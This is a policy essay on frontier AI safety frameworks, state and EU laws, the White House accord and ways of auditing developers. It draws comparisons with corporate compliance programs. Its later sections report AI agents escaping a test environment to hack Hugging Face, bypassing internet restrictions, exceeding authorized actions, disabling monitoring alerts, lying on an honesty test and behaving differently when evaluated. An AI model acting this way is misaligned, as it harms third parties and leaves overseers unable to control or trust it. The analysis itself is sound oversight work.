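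METR's counts also show that companies find it easier to promise to protect their models than to test them thoroughly. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. Only seven commit to testing in a way that doesn't underestimate what the model can do. Companies would want to protect their weights even without a safety policy, because the weights are among their most valuable property, whereas thorough testing mainly gives them reasons to delay a product.

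### What the laws require

California made the framework a legal duty with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the law's main provisions. The law covers developers that have trained a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, or have started to. Its strictest rules apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

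These large developers must publish a framework on their websites and comply with it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework or for making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 fills one of the gaps in the table by requiring large developers to give their risk staff a way to report dangers anonymously. The developer must then send the person who made the report a monthly update on what it has done in response. ADT left fraud reports uninvestigated for years, and a similar rule would at least have shown callers that the company was not acting on them.

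The law is much less specific about the framework itself. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects, such as setting thresholds and using outside testers, but it doesn't have to set its thresholds at any particular level.

The fines are also small compared with the companies' revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the largest fine for one violation. The state could fine a developer for several violations, but the fine alone would not deter one that expects to lose two weeks of sales by finishing its tests.

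New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice gives more detail on how a developer should run its program. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies whose models took at least 10^25 operations to train, unless regulators grant a waiver, and the Code explains how to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies in some other way. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

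Developers that sign the Code agree to define measurable levels of risk and to bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. Signatories must also keep their risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly, which partly matches the sixth compliance requirement. After a serious incident, they must give the regulator a root-cause analysis, which the Justice Department also looks for after a crime.

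Signing brings a modest benefit. According to the European Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because regulators will know less about how they comply.

### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois was the third state to pass a law of this kind, and it closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit. Starting on January 1, 2028, SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to check whether they comply with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency.

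The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer can require this to happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

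The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors gives some idea of how well this might work. Illinois bans any financial interest between the auditor and the developer, as well as pay that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system, and the law includes none of the researchers' remedies, such as random assignment and repeat checks. Publication may help, since readers can compare different developers' audits, but they will see only the redacted versions.

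The scope of the audit is a more basic limit. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but not whether the framework makes anyone safer. A developer with weak thresholds could follow them perfectly and get a clean report. Such a developer would resemble Birch, the device maker with the sincere but ineffective program.

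### Who offers credit

Complying with SB 315 gives a company no legal benefit. The act adds to duties under other laws without relieving anyone of them, so a developer whose model hurts people can't use a clean audit under the act to escape a lawsuit. Two other bills offer something closer to the credit that companies can earn under the sentencing guidelines.

An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given AI developers an advantage in court. Under that draft, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a private organization approved by the state could certify a model as safe. If the model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

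The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer contains that presumption. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

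A court could therefore consider an audit, but the law doesn't specify how much weight it carries or which side it helps. The clause also refers to performing an audit, not to what the auditor found. Like the training sessions that helped Morgan Stanley avoid charges, this is a measure of activity. If judges treat audits as many judges in Edelman's study treated grievance procedures, developers could benefit from hiring an auditor whatever the auditor concludes. Developers would find it much harder to use an audit cosmetically if judges asked to see the findings.

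Anyone applying to be a verifier in California must disclose their methods, and the agency has to set up procedures for suspending verifiers who have conflicts of interest or issue misleading reports. Newsom signed a companion bill the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. Gujarat could also strike auditors off for false reports, but that power alone didn't keep them honest. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues more broadly in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California has to lead on assessing AI safety risks because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to.

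Illinois's SB 3444 would give developers far more. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as introduced in February 2026, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage, if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and adhered to it before releasing the model.
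- It published a report summarizing its test results when it released the model.

The sentencing guidelines take 60% off the fine of an otherwise average company, but only if its program is "generally effective." SB 3444 would remove liability altogether, without requiring the developer's protocol to be effective. The protocol would have to include high-level summaries of subjects such as testing and thresholds, and of "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors. A developer could apparently still qualify if it disclosed that it uses none. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

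The shield would matter most for negligence. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of negligently causing harm that would cost it $5 billion in court, so its expected cost is $5 million a year. An extra safeguard costs $2 million a year and halves the chance. The table shows the developer's yearly cost, in millions of dollars, if it otherwise meets the bill's conditions.

| | No shield | Shield, safeguard not in the protocol | Shield, safeguard in the protocol |
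| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the safeguard | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Skips the safeguard | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Under ordinary liability, the safeguard is worth buying. With the shield, the developer saves money by skipping the safeguard unless it promised the safeguard in its protocol. The developer would then have a strong reason to follow its protocol, but an equally strong reason to promise very little in it.

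But Arlen and Kraakman's argument for credit also applies here. A developer that tests its models thoroughly creates records that injured people could use against it in court, so ordinary liability might lead it to test less. Some protection for companies that test and publish could correct that, but total protection with no check on the quality of the tests is a crude way to do it.

OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444, which critics called unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill stalled in the state senate that spring. After several deadline extensions, it went back to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

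### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," using the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
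2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This is close to the structure a large bank uses for compliance, and it covers much of the second and fifth requirements in the guidelines. The four layers don't include protected reporting, discipline, or publication of the auditor's findings.

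The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord as "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The timing also helps, because the companies can hire auditors now, while Illinois won't require any until 2028. Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code, has now accepted an outside audit in principle. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, so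 there is some value in trying several methods before legislators choose one. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

The case against the accord is that a company loses nothing by ignoring it. Each company can pick a friendly auditor, give it a narrow assignment and keep the report private. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the same weakness, and its members made slower progress than the rest of the industry. The AI companies could do better, since only six have signed and the public is watching them closely, but nothing in the accord ensures that they will.

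The plan to write standards first and legislate later also carries a risk. If the AI companies settle on a weak form of audit, legislators may adopt it simply because everyone already uses it. The sentencing guidelines, for instance, closely resembled terms that defense contractors had already adopted.

### Why a vague framework is easier to keep

Under SB 53 and SB 315, developers write much of the standard that the state enforces against them. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test each new model for 20 working days before release, and another promises "appropriate" outside testing. Both fall behind schedule and give the experts five days. The first has broken its framework and can be fined, while the second can argue that five days was appropriate, and might win. The first company's lawyers would therefore probably suggest vaguer wording.

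The frameworks that METR quotes contain a lot of flexible wording. Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses a critical threshold, and OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. xAI listed numerical thresholds that it "may utilize." Meta made a firmer promise to stop development if a model reached its critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk, but Meta decides whether a model has reached that level.

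This wording isn't necessarily cynical. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as a source of "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these risks. Precise commitments can also be bad ones, because a developer that promises a particular score on a particular test may keep to it after researchers discover that the test measures the wrong thing.

Krawiec argued that companies facing a vague legal standard will fill it in to suit themselves, and the law here gives AI developers room to do that. Some rules leave them less room. The EU Code calls for measurable levels of risk, and RAISE requires more detail than SB 53 does. Under SB 315, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so it would at least have to weaken its promises in public.

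Several companies published frameworks before any state required one and without any legal benefit, which is some evidence that companies have motives besides legal ones. They may have hoped to head off regulation, but they may also have worried about the risks or wanted to look responsible.

The accord is directly concerned with reputation. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes its aim as giving customers and the public greater confidence that advanced AI systems operate safely. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model has good reason to ask how the developer tested it, and a developer caught breaking a safety promise could lose the contract. But customers mostly see what the developer publishes. They can learn from experience that a model makes billing mistakes, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may seem safe to them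 until somebody uses it for that purpose. Customers are therefore better able to reward everyday reliability than precautions against a rare disaster.

Employees know much more, since the people who run the tests can see when a manager shortens them. Some took the job because they care about safety, so a developer that keeps its framework only for show may lose staff who are difficult to replace. Those who stay may become as cynical about the framework as the life insurance agents were about their firm's compliance program. Under SB 53, breaking the framework now violates state law, and the company cannot legally retaliate against any California employee who reports a violation with reasonable cause to believe it happened.

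That protection is also more useful when the framework is precise. An employee of the first developer can report that the outside experts had five days instead of 20. An employee of the second would first have to persuade someone that five days wasn't appropriate.

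## Testing AI developers' safety teams and policies

The Justice Department's three questions about a program's design, authority and results in practice also make sense for a frontier developer's safety program. But nobody has published an examination of such a program as thorough as Shearman & Sterling's work at Wells Fargo. The answers rest mainly on what developers publish, what watchdog groups notice, and what has come out since OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026.

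### Promises on paper

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept these commitments. The commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept the original language. The questions included whether the company had a program to detect insider threats and whether it "empowered" its trust and safety teams. The researchers searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough documentation.

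The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The ambiguity matters most for model weights, because companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all.

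High scores are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company that published a good policy and ignored it would still have earned the point. OpenAI's 83% shows that it documented more of its work than the others did, but the researchers had no way to check whether staff followed the documents. They recommended that governments ask for precise commitments tailored to each company's business and for reports that outsiders can verify.

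A precise commitment at least makes a breach easy to see. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model with a rate of 49%. That could be a coincidence, but it resembles the pollution readings in Gujarat that fell just under the legal limit.

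Gallagher writes from the viewpoint of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. Her examples are the cases the group found objectionable, so they don't show how often developers keep their promises.

She also writes that when California's SB 53 was about to make frameworks legally binding, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. It did this instead of submitting its existing voluntary policy, the detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. By Gallagher's account, the new framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor checking Anthropic's legal compliance would therefore be checking the weaker document. Submitting the weaker document fits the incentive SB 53 gives companies to promise little.

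The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, says the law's lack of detail is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best rules. That is a reasonable argument against putting test scores into a statute, but it gives less support to letting each company choose its own.

### Decisions that cost the company something

Prosecutors ask whether a company has ever stopped a deal because compliance staff objected. The nearest equivalent at a frontier developer is a decision to stop training a model or cancel its release, since the company can lose customers and time either way.

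OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, in line with its written framework, which requires safeguards during development at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

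A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes it to an AI agent, a model carrying out a task on its own, that got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

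A purely cosmetic program would be unlikely to produce decisions this expensive. The shelved release is the best evidence, because OpenAI's own tests prompted the decision to shelve it. The training pauses in August and September came after incidents, when officials were already paying attention. California had announced a formal investigation in August (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A company may pause partly to satisfy investigators. Such a pause can still prevent harm, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if nobody were watching.

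It is also unclear who made these decisions. A delay shows that the safety team has real authority if management agreed to it at the team's request, but not if the lawyers asked for it. As with Alder's cancelled sales, outsiders would need to know how often the team objected and was overruled.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had promised that the company would pause if a model crossed a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

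Gallagher reports two reasons from inside the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

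Karnofsky's reason is serious because it is a version of the problem Arlen and Kraakman described, in which a company is worse off for finding evidence against itself. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge and asked someone outside the company to decide when a model had crossed a threshold, which would have taken the decision away from the people under pressure.

Kaplan's reason is that a developer that pauses alone may lose its position to competitors without making anyone safer if they carry on. US companies made a similar complaint after Congress banned foreign bribery in 1977, and governments eventually responded with a 1997 treaty that committed other wealthy countries to ban it too. The argument therefore supports binding all developers more than it supports releasing Anthropic from its commitment. Still, Anthropic couldn't bind its competitors, and it changed the policy openly instead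 of quietly breaking it.

Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient," because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't accept long delays. Yet Anthropic later stopped some work even without the pledge. In August 2026, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. So a pledge to pause is an imperfect guide to whether a company will pause.

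### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came a few weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had passed the company's warning thresholds on three kinds of hacking test, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that capability and applied the rating as a precaution.

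The Midas Project then claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the group, a "High" cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI didn't appear to have those safeguards in place when it released the model.

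OpenAI denied breaking the framework or the law. It said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy," the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. A spokesperson said the model hadn't shown such autonomy in tests, and that internal experts agreed.

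Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project, another critic, argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public tests of how well AI systems complete tasks on their own. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

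OpenAI thus resolved the uncertainty about hacking cautiously and the uncertainty about autonomy in its own favor. The difference is explained by the test results, which were positive for hacking and negative for autonomy. But a negative result on a test that the company calls a proxy is fairly weak evidence.

The timing is more troubling than the interpretation, because OpenAI published its reading of the rule in the same document that announced the release. Even if the reading was right, the company had decided a disputed question about its own compliance when a different answer could have delayed its product. No one independent was responsible for settling the question beforehand. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating.

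Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 asks so little of companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. Hundreds of agents running on those models got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

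OpenAI did badly on detection, because the victim, Hugging Face, discovered the attack first. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out of the test environment.

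OpenAI did better on disclosure. It announced the incident on July 21, later published a technical report, and cooperated with independent investigations by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Boeing's progress reports to prosecutors, by contrast, stayed secret. It is less clear how complete OpenAI's disclosures about other incidents have been, and California is suing partly over that.

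OpenAI's promised repairs were more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more resources for intervening when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Two months later, an agent still got around its internet restrictions in the episode that led to the September pause. The repairs were evidently incomplete, though this time OpenAI stopped the training run and reported the problem.

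In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports. Developers have little choice but to use AI monitors when thousands of agents produce more text than people can read. But if the monitor and the model have similar weaknesses, both may fail at once.

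The incident also revived the February dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models used on a large scale inside the company. It is unknown whether those safeguards would have stopped the attack.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. His central claim is that the company's statements about safety were misleading. In the complaint, he alleges that:

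- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed protections from those models.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.
- It admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
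- It answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but that wouldn't refute the claim that it misled people.

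Developers can have a legitimate reason to remove a model's protections for a test. A model that OpenAI has trained to refuse hacking requests will look less capable than it is, so a tester who wants an accurate result has to switch the refusals off. But the developer then depends almost entirely on the test environment to contain the model, and California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

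The figure of 80 needs the same care as a count of hotline calls. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Eighty incidents in a thousand tests would mean something different from 80 in ten million, and the total also depends on how hard the company looked for them.

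No court has ruled on the claims. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on November 22. If the case goes ahead, the state could obtain internal records and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which would reveal far more about how the safety program works than the company's publications. A settlement could end the case first.

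### Who should check the developers

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews. The researchers expect staff to follow the framework more carefully when they know a review is coming, and sometimes to tell the reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior management.

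They describe versions of the review that range from minimalist to comprehensive:

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Also internal reports, interviews and technical systems |
| Standard | The framework as written | A detailed list of controls drawn from the framework |
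| Published | The fact that a review took place | A summary report |
| Effect of a failure | Nothing is delayed | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months |

Alder, the device maker with the cosmetic program, could probably pass the minimalist review, because its documents are in order and the reviewer would look at little else. It could then announce that it had been reviewed. The comprehensive review would be much harder to pass with good documents alone, since interviews and technical records might contradict them.

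Thorough reviews risk leaks, because reviewers see security arrangements and other secrets that a thief or a foreign government would want. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive material in a supervised room. Staff may also censor themselves in interviews, and a mistaken clean report could create false confidence.

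A more basic weakness is that the developer would normally choose and pay the reviewer, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. As in the Gujarat trial, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer, assign reviewers itself and have a second team repeat part of the work. Repeating a test on a model is easier than remeasuring a bribe, provided the developer keeps the exact version tested. But few organizations can test frontier models, and some may depend on the developers for access or future work. If all the reviewers want good relations with the same few companies, assigning them at random would achieve less than it did in Gujarat.

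Like the Illinois audit, these reviews would not show whether the framework itself is adequate. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules companies follow and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. She also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, under which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. If developers could choose among those bodies, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one.

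Internal audit avoids some of the secrecy problem because the auditors already work for the company. Jonas Schuett, one of Homewood's co-authors, has argued separately that frontier developers need an internal audit team that is independent of the executives and reports to the board. Such a team could look at test results every week instead of once a year. But Wells Fargo also had internal auditors, and they approved its controls without asking why so many employees were cheating. Auditors at an AI developer would make a similar mistake if they confirmed that the safety team had run every required test without asking whether the tests could have detected the danger.

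The newest proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the company while it develops its models. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in September 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. An evaluator working there in the week before a release can see whether a manager shortens a test, but a reviewer who arrives months later may never find out.

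Embedded evaluators resemble the monitors that prosecutors impose on companies, but they have less legal backing. A company that obstructs a monitor risks prosecution, while a developer that invites an evaluator voluntarily can end the arrangement. Evaluators would be more convincingly independent if they had fixed terms, were paid from a common fund, and could publish findings without the developer's permission. They should probably also rotate, because people who work beside a team for months tend to see its problems as the team does.

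### Where the comparison with compliance programs fails

Most of what safety frameworks cover has no settled definition of a violation, whereas bribery has a legal definition, and investigators who have the facts can usually agree on whether a payment was a bribe. Google's framework promises new safety tests after "a material increase in performance," and Google and its critics could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether it had broken that promise. In February 2026, according to Gallagher, an updated version of Google's Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its existing tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then that it had carried out additional ones. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that people had been using a new model for a week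 without published tests of it.

The penalty in the California case could depend heavily on how the court defines a violation. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million customers who had read a misleading statement.

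There are also very few events to count. Wells Fargo's branches opened millions of accounts, so a sample of a thousand could have exposed the problem. A frontier developer might release ten major models in a few years, and the harm its framework is meant to prevent may never have happened before. If each release had a 25% chance of causing a disaster, a developer would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten releases without one (0.75^10), so ten disaster-free releases wouldn't rule out even that high a risk with the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1% per release would take about 300 disaster-free releases.

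A company that pays a bribe can be caught, fined and made to improve its program. But some of the harms that frameworks address, such as an engineered pandemic, might leave no chance to learn from the first failure. Evaluators therefore have to rely on near misses, including escapes from test environments, and on planted problems. For example, an outsider could slip records of known misbehavior into the logs that a developer's monitors read, and count how many the monitors flag. That would measure detection without a real incident, though it wouldn't show whether the monitors could recognize kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to plant.

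People who test AI developers' safety policies also usually have less access to evidence. Most of what the public knows about Wells Fargo and Boeing comes from people who could search emails or compel answers. The Midas Project has only public documents, and reviewers and embedded evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them. California has subpoena power, but by the state's own account it has produced little so far.

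Finally, an AI model, unlike a bank account, can behave differently when an auditor examines it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. Its engineers deliberately installed software that reduced emissions during official tests, whereas a model may pick up a similar pattern in training without anyone intending it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in tasks that look like tests, and 80% of the evaluators' tasks look like tests. The evaluators would measure a rate of 1%, a fifth of the true one. Even a completely honest safety team could publish that figure. To correct it, the team would have to compare the tests with records of the model in ordinary use, and those records depend on the monitoring that some of OpenAI's agents were able to switch off.
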